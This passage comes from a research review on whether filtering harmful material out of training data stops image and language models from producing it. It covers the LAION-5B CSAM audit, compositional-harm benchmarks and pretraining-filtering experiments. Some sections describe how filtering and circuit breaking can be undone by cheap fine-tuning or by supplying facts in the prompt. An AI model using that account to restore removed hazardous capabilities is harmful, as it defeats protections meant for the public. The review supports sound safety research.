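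The amount of training matters too. Sethi and colleagues followed a model as it learned to draw a requested number of circles. It drew the right number 14% of the time after 30,000 training steps, 95% after 120,000 and 100% after about 200,000. The training images stayed the same throughout. The error on the noise-removal task hardly changed over this period, so a developer watching only that error wouldn't have noticed the improvement. If the researchers had stopped early, they might have concluded that the model needed more images.

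In the experiments with coloured shapes, about ten blue circles were enough to teach a model to change an object's colour. That is far below the thresholds for faces and styles, perhaps because a colour is much simpler than a face. Models also produce some concepts much less often than their share of the training data would suggest. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls these suppressed blindspots and gives the example of a model that fails to draw an object on a white background.

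The number of images a model needs to learn a concept depends on the concept, the quality of the images, the length of training and the definition of success. A developer therefore can't treat any number below the lowest published estimate, about 200 images, as safe. The estimates are also for individual people and artists. A broad category such as "dog" or "child" may need a different number, particularly if the model can generalize from related images.

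### A cartoon character newer than the model

To test what a perfect filter would achieve, Creţu and colleagues needed a concept that was certainly missing from a model's training data. They used an existing version of Stable Diffusion and Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon released in November 2022, after the model was trained. Unlike their filtering experiments, this test covers the whole model, including the text encoder.

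The researchers requested Sprigatito by name and with 20 descriptions written by ChatGPT, repeating each request five times. None of the pictures showed the character. This doesn't rule out rare successes, since a model that succeeded 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing a hundred times in a row. Still, the filtered models succeeded far more often, producing a child wearing glasses in more than one in five attempts.

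The model had presumably seen plenty of cats and cartoon animals, so it had much of what it needed to draw something similar. But a description leaves many details open. Suppose a character's design depends on ten details, such as the shape of the ears, and each has four possibilities. That makes about a million possible designs. A description that specifies six of the details still leaves 256, and only one of them is the right character. A longer description would leave fewer, but the model would have to follow all of it correctly.

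After further training on a small set of pictures of Sprigatito, the model could then draw the character wearing glasses, and one of the researchers counted 87 successes in 100 pictures. The researchers wondered whether the name had helped, because it contains "gatito", Spanish for "kitten". When they repeated the experiment with the letters of the name scrambled, they eventually reached 85 successes in 100, so the familiar word was not essential.

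Creţu and colleagues conclude that even perfect filtering can't protect a model that other people are able to train further.

### A model trained without art

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) excluded a whole category rather than a single character. They trained an image generator on photographs, leaving out paintings, drawings and other artwork, to test whether a model has to learn from large amounts of art before it can pick up an artist's style from a few examples.

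The researchers started with a collection of ordinary photographs, which contained art only incidentally, such as a tapestry on a wall. They first deleted images whose captions contained art-related words, then used a model that compares pictures with text to delete images that closely matched such words. The two steps removed 4.7% and 16.7% of the images, leaving 9.11 million. Before filtering, the researchers found artwork in 315 of 10,000 images they checked by hand, or about 3%, so most of the deleted images must have contained no art.

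The filter worked well on paintings but less well on some other kinds of art. Paintings appeared in 36 of the 10,000 images checked before filtering and in none of the 10,000 checked afterwards, while images with sculptures fell only from 120 to 29. About 70 of the 10,000 filtered images still contained some artwork, which would mean about 65,000 in the whole collection. Although the sample contained no paintings, the collection could still include up to about 2,700 images with them, at the usual 95% confidence level. The model's training images were therefore nearly, but not completely, free of art.

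The researchers also took more care than usual over what the other parts of the model were trained on. They trained the autoencoder on the filtered photographs and chose a text encoder trained only on text, though that text may have included descriptions of Cubism.

They then adapted the model separately to each of 17 artists, using no more than 50 paintings per artist. They showed people three of an artist's works and asked which of two new pictures matched the style better. After removing unreliable answers, they had 2,242 responses from 42 people. Viewers preferred the adapted model to Stable Diffusion 76.2% of the time when Stable Diffusion received only the artist's name. The adapted model had an advantage in this comparison because it had just trained on the artist's paintings.

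In a fairer test, Stable Diffusion received the same kind of adaptation. Its original training data included an estimated 191 million images with artwork. When both models repainted existing pictures in an artist's style, viewers rated the results about equally. The art in Stable Diffusion's original training data therefore gave it little or no advantage once both models had trained on examples of the style.

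Prior exposure to art mattered more with a method that takes a style from reference pictures without training the model further. This method scored 0.47 for style similarity with Stable Diffusion but 0.22 with the art-free model. When viewers compared the adapted art-free model's pictures with those this method produced using Stable Diffusion, they chose the adapted model's only 31.5% of the time. Viewers usually chose real artworks over either model's pictures. They chose the adapted model's pictures 17.5% of the time and those of Stable Diffusion, given only the artist's name, 11.1% of the time.

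Ren and colleagues then tried to trace where the styles came from by estimating which five training images contributed most to a given picture. For a picture in the style of Picasso, all five were from the small set of paintings. For pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top images were ordinary photographs. The researchers suggest that photographs may already contain the foundations of visual style, such as vivid colours and organic shapes. But they give only examples and don't report an overall share for photographs. A stronger test would remove those photographs, retrain the model and check whether it reproduced the style less well.

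Fifty or fewer paintings were enough here, well below the 208 to 416 images that Verma and colleagues estimated a model needs to learn an artist's style. But their estimates apply to ordinary training, in which a few hundred paintings are scattered among hundreds of millions or billions of other images. Adaptation instead trains the model repeatedly on the same few pictures in one style. Leftover images too few to teach a model a style during its original training could still be enough for someone who collects them and trains the model on them alone.

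### Concepts that words can describe and concepts a model has to see

These studies support a distinction between two kinds of missing concept. A concept is *describable* for a model if the model has already learned the parts and a request can specify how to combine them. A blue triangle is describable for a model that has learned blue and triangles separately. Other concepts, such as Sprigatito or a particular stranger's face, have to be learned from images because no practical description specifies enough of their appearance. A request for "a man with a grey beard" will produce a man with a grey beard, but he will almost certainly not look like the stranger.

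Whether a concept is describable depends on the model as well as the concept. Most people could draw a ladybird from the description "a small red beetle with black spots", but the models that Sundara Rajan and colleagues trained only on dogs and related animals had no beetles in their training images. A model trained on a wide range of photographs has learned many more parts that it can combine, so many more concepts are describable for it.

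The distinction also depends on how exact the result has to be. A model that has seen horses and stripes but no zebras might draw a striped horse that most people would accept as a zebra. A zoologist who wanted the stripe pattern of a particular species might have to supply photographs. Similarly, Creţu and colleagues counted only Sprigatito as a success, but someone who wanted any cartoon kitten would have been satisfied much sooner.

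Artistic style is a borderline case. Some of Lichtenstein's style is easy to put into words, such as bold outlines and flat colours, and a model may learn these from photographs of signs and packaging. The rest may have to come from his paintings. *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data* (2023) presents two ways to create painting styles with a model trained without human art, one of them inspired by natural images. But inventing a style is much easier than reproducing a particular artist's, because many different results count as success.

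CSAM is a broad category rather than a particular image or character, and a typical web collection contains many lawful examples of both its components. For a model trained on such a collection, CSAM is therefore more like the blue triangle than Sprigatito, so the failure to produce Sprigatito from descriptions is little reason to think that a target-clean training set would be enough. A component-clean set would offer more protection if a model had to see the missing component to learn it, but this may not be true of childhood, since age is continuous.

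## What released image generators show

Researchers have documented that some released image generators can produce CSAM. This does not prove that a model can combine children with sexual content after seeing them only separately, because there are other possible causes. Suppose someone posts a blue triangle made with a released model. The model may have combined blue with triangles, but the company's training data may also have contained blue triangles, or a user may have fine-tuned the model on them after its release. If the software can edit pictures, the user may have uploaded a triangle and asked only for a change of colour.

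A picture alone rarely shows which of these routes produced it, because they can all produce much the same picture. Suppose a model draws a correct blue triangle in 99% of attempts if it trained on blue triangles and in 95% if it didn't, which is realistic given the experiments with simple shapes. One correct picture then multiplies the odds that blue triangles were in the training data by 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, which raises a 50% probability to about 51%.

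With thousands of attempts, a tester could distinguish a 99% success rate from a 95% one, but could use the difference to identify the training set only if they already knew which rate to expect with each. Learning those rates requires training the model both ways, as Creţu and colleagues did with and without their child filter, and a released model usually has no second version for comparison.

Outsiders can sometimes examine the training data instead. They could do this for early versions of Stable Diffusion because the non-profit LAION had published the dataset that Stability AI drew on.

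### Auditing LAION-5B without looking at the images

The collection, LAION-5B, had more than 5.85 billion entries. Each contained a link to an image on the public web, a caption and a few other details, such as an estimate of how likely the image was to be sexual. LAION did not distribute the images, so anyone training a model had to download them from the links.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, tried to measure how much CSAM itself might have contributed to the training of models on this collection. David Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research institute that studied the misuse of technology. In a passage quoted by The Blaze, he writes that the group had assumed in earlier work that models produced CSAM by combining two concepts. If the training data contained CSAM, that assumption would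 need better support.

The researchers couldn't simply open the links and look. Thiel described their method in an interview with Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, published as *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). It had several stages:

1. The researchers used the information in the dataset to select entries for checking.
2. They sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image and compares its fingerprint with those of known CSAM. The images never reached the researchers' own computers.
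3. They sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff could lawfully view the images and weed out mistakes.
4. They used the confirmed matches to choose more entries, and scanned those as well.
5. To find material that no investigator had catalogued, they ran a classifier from Thorn in a temporary cloud system and sent its strongest results to C3P.
6. They compared the exact file fingerprints listed in the dataset with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

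The project began when an outside party reported suspicious entries. PhotoDNA found no matches in that first sample, so the researchers could easily have concluded that the collection was clean. They found CSAM only after changing how they chose entries.

The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the researchers examined more than 32 million entries, or about 0.5% of the collection. They identified 3,226 suspected cases, as 404 Media reported, and obtained outside confirmation for 1,008. The report calls its count a significant undercount. IT World Canada lists reasons including incomplete lists of known material and images that had disappeared from the web. About 30% of the links the researchers checked were dead. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number was probably at least 30% higher, and his gut feeling was that it could be two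 to five times what they had found.

LAION had filtered the collection with keywords and its own image classifier before publishing it. Thiel said LAION could have removed all known CSAM while assembling the collection, with help from a child-safety organisation.

### Withdrawal and reissue

LAION withdrew the collection on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. If LAION had deleted only the illegal entries, anyone with an old copy could have compared it with the new one and obtained a list of links to CSAM. LAION therefore deleted tens of millions of other entries at the same time, so that comparing the two versions would not reveal which links were illegal.

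LAION released the cleaned collection, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 with about 5.5 billion entries. It had computed fingerprints of the original images in early 2023. It compared these with about 16.2 million fingerprints from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds and removes CSAM online, and with others from Thiel (LAION, 2024). LAION removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported, without opening any of them. It also released a stricter version with most sexual images of any kind removed.

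LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to potential CSAM known to its partners, and estimates that more than half of them were dead in 2024. These figures are useful to someone downloading the images in 2024, but they don't put an upper limit on how much CSAM earlier models trained on, because a link that was dead in 2024 may have worked in 2022. The fingerprints also match only identical files, so they would miss a resized copy. LAION concluded that current filters alone aren't reliable enough to keep CSAM out of collections of this size.

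In 2025, C3P reported that the NudeNet research collection, like LAION-5B, contained CSAM. Researchers had used NudeNet to train software for detecting nudity, and C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the collection, or used a classifier trained on it.

### Why early Stable Diffusion models prove little

Thiel told Hendrix that developers trained the first models on a broad section of LAION-5B. That section included ordinary pictures of children, sexual images of adults, and the category in which the researchers had found most of the CSAM. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that popular models trained directly on CSAM. Stability AI replied that it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Outsiders can't tell how much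 CSAM that filter removed without a record of the images Stability AI downloaded and kept.

On this evidence, the early Stable Diffusion models were not target-clean, so their outputs can't prove that a model generalises to prohibited content it never saw. The 1,008 confirmed cases of CSAM made up only about one in 5.8 million entries in the collection, but even a share that small can matter. Verma and colleagues estimate that about one image in six million was enough for a model to imitate a celebrity, though a whole category of images may need a different share.

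The audit also doesn't prove that the models can generate CSAM because they trained on examples of it. Fortune (2023) reports that the Stanford group thinks the images are "likely" influencing what the models can generate. But the models had also trained on both lawful components, so they might have produced CSAM without any examples of it. To measure what the examples contributed, researchers would have to train the same model with and without them, which they can't lawfully do.

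Fine-tuning makes attribution even harder. Thiel estimated that users had made thousands of adapted versions of one early release, many of them better than the original at producing explicit images. A picture found online may come from any of these versions, whose makers rarely publish their training data.

Withdrawing the collection had no effect on models that already existed. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that when the cleaned version appeared, Thiel praised the improvements but asked companies to stop distributing the older models. That same week, the company Runway ML removed an early version of Stable Diffusion from a public download site, but users who had already downloaded it kept their copies.

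### Stable Diffusion 2 and its filtered data

For Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, Stability AI removed training images that a classifier had rated as likely to be sexual. This was a step towards a component-clean training set, with sexual content rather than children as the missing component. The filtering should also have removed much of the known CSAM, because LAION found nearly all its matches among entries that its own classifier had rated as very likely to be sexual.

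But "filtered" can mean different levels of cleaning. The first filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and Stability AI used a much looser one in further training for version 2.1. Either filter could have missed sexual images, just as the filters meant to remove images of children in the retraining study missed some.

Thiel reports that users were dissatisfied with the later, more heavily filtered versions. This suggests that the filtering had some effect, but Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, which changed how the model responded to many requests. Comparing versions 1 and 2 therefore can't isolate the effect of the filter.

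*TwoHamsters* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, tested ten image generators, including one from the version 2 series, on concepts that are harmless separately but harmful together. For example, a mosque and a pig are ordinary subjects, but a picture combining them may be meant to insult Muslims. The researchers chose 51 such pairs in ten categories, including hate, violence and political content, and wrote or collected about 17,500 requests.

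All ten models, including the one from the version 2 series, produced the unsafe combination in at least 59% of the tests, and the highest rate was above 99%. Removing sexual images therefore did not make a model safe against harmful combinations in general, which is unsurprising because most of the pairs had nothing to do with sex.

Some of the remaining pictures may have counted as safe only because the model failed to draw what was requested. Zhang and colleagues used an automated judge that counted a picture as unsafe only if it was harmful and showed both concepts. If a model was asked to draw a mosque and a pig but left out the pig, the picture counted as a successful defence. Some of the models drew single concepts correctly only about 89% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would get both concepts right in 0.89 × 0.89, or 79%, of pictures, so about a fifth would count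 as defended because of drawing errors alone. Zhang and colleagues found that models that followed instructions better generally produced more unsafe combinations, as one would expect if some of the apparent safety came from failed drawings.

The judge was also imperfect. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.83 on pictures from the benchmark, but only at 0.49 on pictures from another collection. The finding that unsafe combinations are common is more reliable than any exact percentage.

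The benchmark has the same attribution problem as the blue triangle, because Zhang and colleagues tested finished models and did not establish which pairs had appeared together in training. Many offensive combinations are old stereotypes, and a web collection may well contain pictures of them. The results do show how much harmless data component-cleaning could remove. To prevent the example above, a developer would have to remove every mosque or every pig from the training data, and then do something similar for the other 50 pairs. The methods tested for removing concepts after training either left most of the problem or damaged harmless concepts.

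### Apparent minors in images requested as adults

A prohibited combination can also appear when nobody asks for it. According to ATHENE (2026), a German cybersecurity research centre, researchers generated 400,000 erotic images with six widely used models, specifying adults in every request. All six models produced some people whom age-estimation software classified as minors, and the share was as high as 36%. The study, *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models*, examined how this varied with the requests and the people's visible characteristics.

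The 36% is the highest share reported, not an average, and it depends on software that estimates age from appearance. Such software can be badly wrong near a legal age limit. If everyone in a set of pictures looked 20 and the software's estimates varied around that age with a standard deviation of three years, it would classify about a quarter of them as under 18. It could just as easily classify someone who looks 16 as an adult. Human ratings would help establish how many of the pictures an ordinary viewer would think show a minor.

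The researchers generated the pictures themselves, so they knew which models had made them, as is rarely the case with pictures found online. They still couldn't identify the cause. The training data may have contained prohibited images, or sexual images of adults who looked young. The models may also have combined sexual content with youthful features learned from other pictures. Because these requests were for adults, a developer can't rely on refusing requests for prohibited content and also has to check the pictures.

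### Counts of AI-generated CSAM found online

IWF analysts assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images as CSAM in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%, 2026 Half-Year Figures Top Entire* (2026). The IWF also found 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026). For comparison, it processed 312,030 confirmed reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, though that figure counts reports, not individual images.

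These numbers are strong evidence that people are producing CSAM with AI despite existing safeguards. They are much weaker evidence of which models people use, and almost no evidence of what those models were trained on. Newswav's *‘Infinite violations’* explains that IWF analysts label an image as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes, the victim identifies it as AI-generated, or its creator has left information about how they used AI. An analyst can apply all of these tests without learning which model made the image.

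The trend is also hard to interpret. One person with one adapted model can make thousands of pictures, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean that more models can make them. There may be more users or faster software, or analysts may have become better at finding the pictures. The count could also fall while the problem grew, because better generators make fewer obvious errors and analysts may mistake more of their pictures for photographs.

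Some of the material also starts from photographs of real children. Report Remove, a service that helps children keep intimate images of themselves off the internet, had received 420 reports in 2026 of pictures that children believed someone had faked or manipulated, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025. When a user supplies the photograph, the resulting picture doesn't show that the model could have generated a child from its training data alone.

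### Records that would settle the cause

Thiel wants companies with closed models to make their training data open to public audit too. LAION-5B shows why a general description of the data wouldn't be enough. Its links were public, but nobody outside the companies could establish which images were still online when they downloaded them, or which ones their filters kept. To trace an output to its cause, investigators would need more specific records:

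| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints of every image used, at each stage of training | Whether known prohibited images were in the data |
| Detection methods and their miss rates, for the prohibited content and for each component | How many unknown examples probably remained |
| The same information for the text encoder and autoencoder | Whether a ready-made part had already learned the missing concept |
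| The exact model version, request, settings and starting noise behind an output | Whether the original model or an adapted one made the picture |
| Tests on stand-in concepts, with refusals and output checks switched off | What the model itself can produce |

The developer would have to keep the fingerprints after training, because child-safety organisations continue to add newly discovered images to their lists, and a training set that passes a check one year may fail it the next. A company that won't publish its data could give an independent auditor access to the fingerprints and samples of the images.

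The fourth record would make it possible to test where a picture came from. With the same parameters, request, settings and starting noise, a diffusion model should produce nearly the same picture. If the original release reproduces a disputed picture, later fine-tuning isn't needed to explain it. If it produces something quite different, an adapted version is the more likely source. Anyone could run this test on a harmless picture, but tests on suspected CSAM would have to be left to people with legal authority.

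If these records showed that a training set contained no images of the prohibited combination and that the unmodified model had generated one, they would refute the claim that a model produces only what was in its training data. The developer of a hosted service could keep all of these records. The developer of an open-weight model could document the training data, but wouldn't know what users later did with the model or which version made a particular picture.

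## Filtering experiments on language models

Outsiders can't compare a released image generator with a copy trained on different pictures, but researchers have built matched pairs of language models trained on different text. Developers also apply the data-based safety argument to language models, reasoning that a model shouldn't be able to explain how to make a biological weapon if its training text never did.

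The argument is easier to test with text than with images. A multiple-choice question has one right answer, so a computer can mark thousands of them. Researchers can also study a lawful substitute for a hazardous topic, such as medicine, or the less sensitive biology related to that topic.

Several leading developers said in 2025 that they filter harmful text out of their training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of them gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

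### Removing a subject and retraining

In a public experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, more than 8% of the collection. A looser version ran some of the flagged documents through a classifier and restored those classified as harmless.

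The researchers tested the models on a public set of four-option questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

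The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but retained some ability. They showed no overall loss on tests of reading, common sense and other academic subjects. This is a much cleaner result than the child filters achieved with photographs.

The filtered models could still use information included in a request. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when they were given the abstract. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself, although the researchers point out that the person using it could too.

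Circuit breaking, a different safeguard, did reduce the models' ability to use the abstracts. It trains a finished model so that hazardous text no longer produces the same internal activity. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried.

They also added false information about the subject to the training data, expecting it to strengthen the effect of filtering. It gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the questions.

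### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a similar experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents. Accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). The models' general abilities did not drop significantly.

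The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to lose. It scored below the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues got on the same benchmark's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can have a selective effect, but it provides little evidence about how well filtering would suppress this knowledge in a model that was good at the subject.

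Chen and colleagues also found that a detector can do well in testing and fail in use. Their most accurate detector was a large language model with written instructions about what to flag. Running it over the whole collection would have cost too much, so they used it as a second check on documents that a cheaper detector had flagged. Models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers had measured the detectors' accuracy on documents written by a language model, and they suggest that real web pages were too different from those documents.

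### What happens as models get larger

Creţu and colleagues expected filtering to protect large image generators less than small ones. Experiments with text seem at first to show the opposite. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text while trying to preserve knowledge of biology, and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size.

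The largest model trained without medical documents predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. Removing individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents lowered that fraction to less than one seven-thousandth. The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

Removing single phrases works better than removing whole documents because useful fragments often appear in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model trained on English web pages. Some of those pages quoted a sentence or two of French, and the model learned some basic French from them. A filter that judged whole documents would have had to delete many English pages to remove those sentences. The same problem arises with images when a child appears in the background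 of a photograph of something else.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) also found that the gap widened, in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But filtering worked much less well when only part of the unwanted text was labelled. They got better results from a network with a small removable module for each sensitive subject, which resembles the detachable branch that Sundara Rajan and colleagues built for images.

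A larger filtered model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still know more about the subject than a smaller filtered model, because the unfiltered model may improve faster with size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in models trained on protein sequences instead of words, with virus proteins removed from the training data. On one test, the largest filtered model's improvement on virus proteins from being larger was about 36% of the unfiltered model's (95% interval, 13% to 60%). It must have learned this from other proteins. So the widening gap in the text results doesn't contradict what Creţu and colleagues expect.

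### How much further training the effect survives

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on the material its developer removed from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens of text on the hazardous subject, and report that their filtered models resisted relearning it throughout. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training.

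But 305 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the original training data, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing. They treat the 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost ability, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say the models withstood them. In Maiwald and colleagues' own experiments with proteins, fine-tuning on the removed data restored nearly all the lost performance, and this cost about $80 even for the largest model. They conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable.

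These prices apply only if the attacker already has the right data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. For many subjects, obtaining the data may therefore be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that filtering gave far less resistance. They removed medical documents from the training data, then counted how many tokens of medical articles each filtered model needed before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model. They also tested a stronger method, regularly interrupting training to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

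| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 2,090,000 |

For the largest model, 100,000 tokens is about one part in 200,000 of its original training data. Relative to their own original training data, the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood about a hundred times as much further training. The two studies used different subjects and model sizes, and they also measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* counted correct answers, while the other study measured how well models predicted medical articles. A model can get better at that by learning the articles' vocabulary and layout, which may take little text, without learning the answer to any particular medical question. A developer who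 reports that a filter's effect lasted through a certain amount of training therefore also needs to say what the model had relearned by then.

The suppression method made models up to 20 times as resistant as filtering alone did, with little damage to general ability. But it trains the model on some of the removed documents, so a developer who used it couldn't claim that the model had never been trained on the subject. It can't be used for CSAM, because that would mean training on the illegal images.

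### Inferring a fact that no document states

A filter can remove every statement of a fact but leave clues to it scattered through other documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can put such clues together. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on statements about the distance between known cities and a place called "City 50337". A statement might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. No statement named the city or described anything in it.

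One distance places the city on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance shows which point is right. The researchers used only reference cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't just name a city near one of them. They also added small errors to the distances so that they wouldn't exactly match figures the model had memorised.

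The researchers trained ten models, using different code numbers for the cities, such as City 50337 for Paris. Each model learned about five hidden cities at once, from roughly 5,000 statements of distances per city. When asked which city a code number stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. A model that knew the five cities but not which code number belonged to each would have scored 20%. The models could also choose a typical food from the right country when the other options came from neighbouring countries. They answered without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again.

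The same approach worked on other puzzles. After training on individual input-output pairs from an unnamed mathematical function, such as adding 14, a model could often write down the function. Models did poorly on a harder version that mixed examples from two functions, with no names to tell them apart. GPT-4, a stronger model, did better than GPT-3.5 on all four puzzles the researchers gave to both.

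The experiment shows that a model can learn something that no training document states, but not that it could reconstruct a whole hazardous subject from clues. GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to work out that the code number referred to it. The researchers also supplied thousands of clues about the same few places in a consistent format, whereas clues in text collected from the web would be mixed with huge amounts of irrelevant material. They think the models of 2024 were unlikely to be able to piece together clues in cases that matter for safety, which would need much more complex reasoning.

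Later studies have found more successes and a clear limit. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a follow-up in which researchers trained models to make risky choices without ever calling the choices risky. When asked, some of the models described themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this with the hidden-city result because in both, a model found a pattern across many separate examples.

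The limit appears when a model has to link two new facts. Suppose it learns from one document that Anna is married to Ben, and from another that Ben was born in Oslo. To say where Anna's husband was born, it has to combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested this with invented facts on four language models. The models recalled each fact perfectly. They combined the facts well when they could write out the steps first, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises research on a possible cause: a model may retrieve the linking fact ("Ben") internally, but its later layers often fail to use it.

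The hidden-city models answered questions about food, which also takes two steps, perhaps because only the link between the code number and Paris was new to them. They had already learned about French food, whereas the models that failed had to combine two invented facts. That failure offers little protection, because users can ask a model to write out its reasoning.

### Missing facts and missing combinations

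The experiments with text and images suggest that filtering works better when the harm depends on specific facts that the model can't work out from the remaining data than when the model only has to combine things it already knows. This is an inference from separate studies, none of which compared the two cases directly.

Suppose the code to a safe is a six-digit number that appears in only one document. A model trained without that document can write any six-digit number, but nothing in its training data indicates which of the million possibilities is right. A request for a blue triangle, by contrast, supplies the combination of color and shape that the training data lacked. The cartoon character missing from the training data was more like the code, because a description left too many details unspecified.

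The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* fit this account. They succeeded when the request included an abstract containing the necessary facts, but failed when they had to rely on their own knowledge.

Repeated attempts also help much more with pictures than with multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random on a four-option question gives a 96% chance of picking the right answer at least once in 11 tries, but this is no help unless the guesser can tell which try was right. A person who wants a picture of a blue triangle can recognise one immediately and discard the failures.

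O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments, including *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), that filtered toxic and other harmful text out of training data. After safety training, the models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Rathi and Radford point out that a model trained without toxic text has still seen the words toxic text uses, but in other contexts. An insult made of ordinary words is a new combination of familiar parts, like the blue triangle.

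CSAM seems closer to the insult than to the code, because a model doesn't need a secret fact to produce it. If so, the strong results from filtering out biological knowledge are a poor guide to what removing CSAM alone would achieve.

Several findings don't fit a neat division. The hidden-city experiment shows that a model can sometimes derive a missing fact, and the protein models improved on virus proteins without training on any. A model can also fail to combine parts it has learned. Language models couldn't link two invented facts without writing out the steps, and Jeong and colleagues' image models struggled with new pairs in scenes with several objects.

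Filter quality may also explain part of the difference. O'Brien and colleagues deleted any document with two suspicious terms, while the child filters missed thousands of pictures. A text filter that missed more might have looked just as ineffective, as the results with partly labelled text suggest. Sundara Rajan and colleagues suppressed whole classes of object in an image generator, so filtering can work on images when a component is really missing from the training data.

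Researchers could test this inference directly by removing an arbitrary fact and a combination of familiar ideas from the same collection of text, with equally thorough filters. For example, they could delete every mention of a village's population and every story in which a baker repairs a clock, but keep the other stories about bakers and clocks. If the inference is right, a model trained on the remaining text would write a convincing story about a baker repairing a clock but would have to guess the population.

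## What the law prohibits and how models can lawfully be tested

Testing an image generator for CSAM is legally harder than testing a language model's medical knowledge, because a successful request creates an illegal picture. In the United Kingdom and the United States, the main criminal offences depend on what a picture shows and what someone does with it. The European Union is adding a rule about what an AI system can produce. None of these laws exempts a picture on the grounds that the model that made it was trained without harmful images.

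### Pictures and tools in UK law

British law covered realistic computer-made images long before diffusion models existed. According to a Mondaq article, Parliament amended the Protection of Children Act 1978 in 1994 to include "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. The 1978 Act makes it an offence to distribute or show an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child, and the Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes it an offence to possess one. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers certain prohibited images of children that don't look like photographs, such as cartoons.

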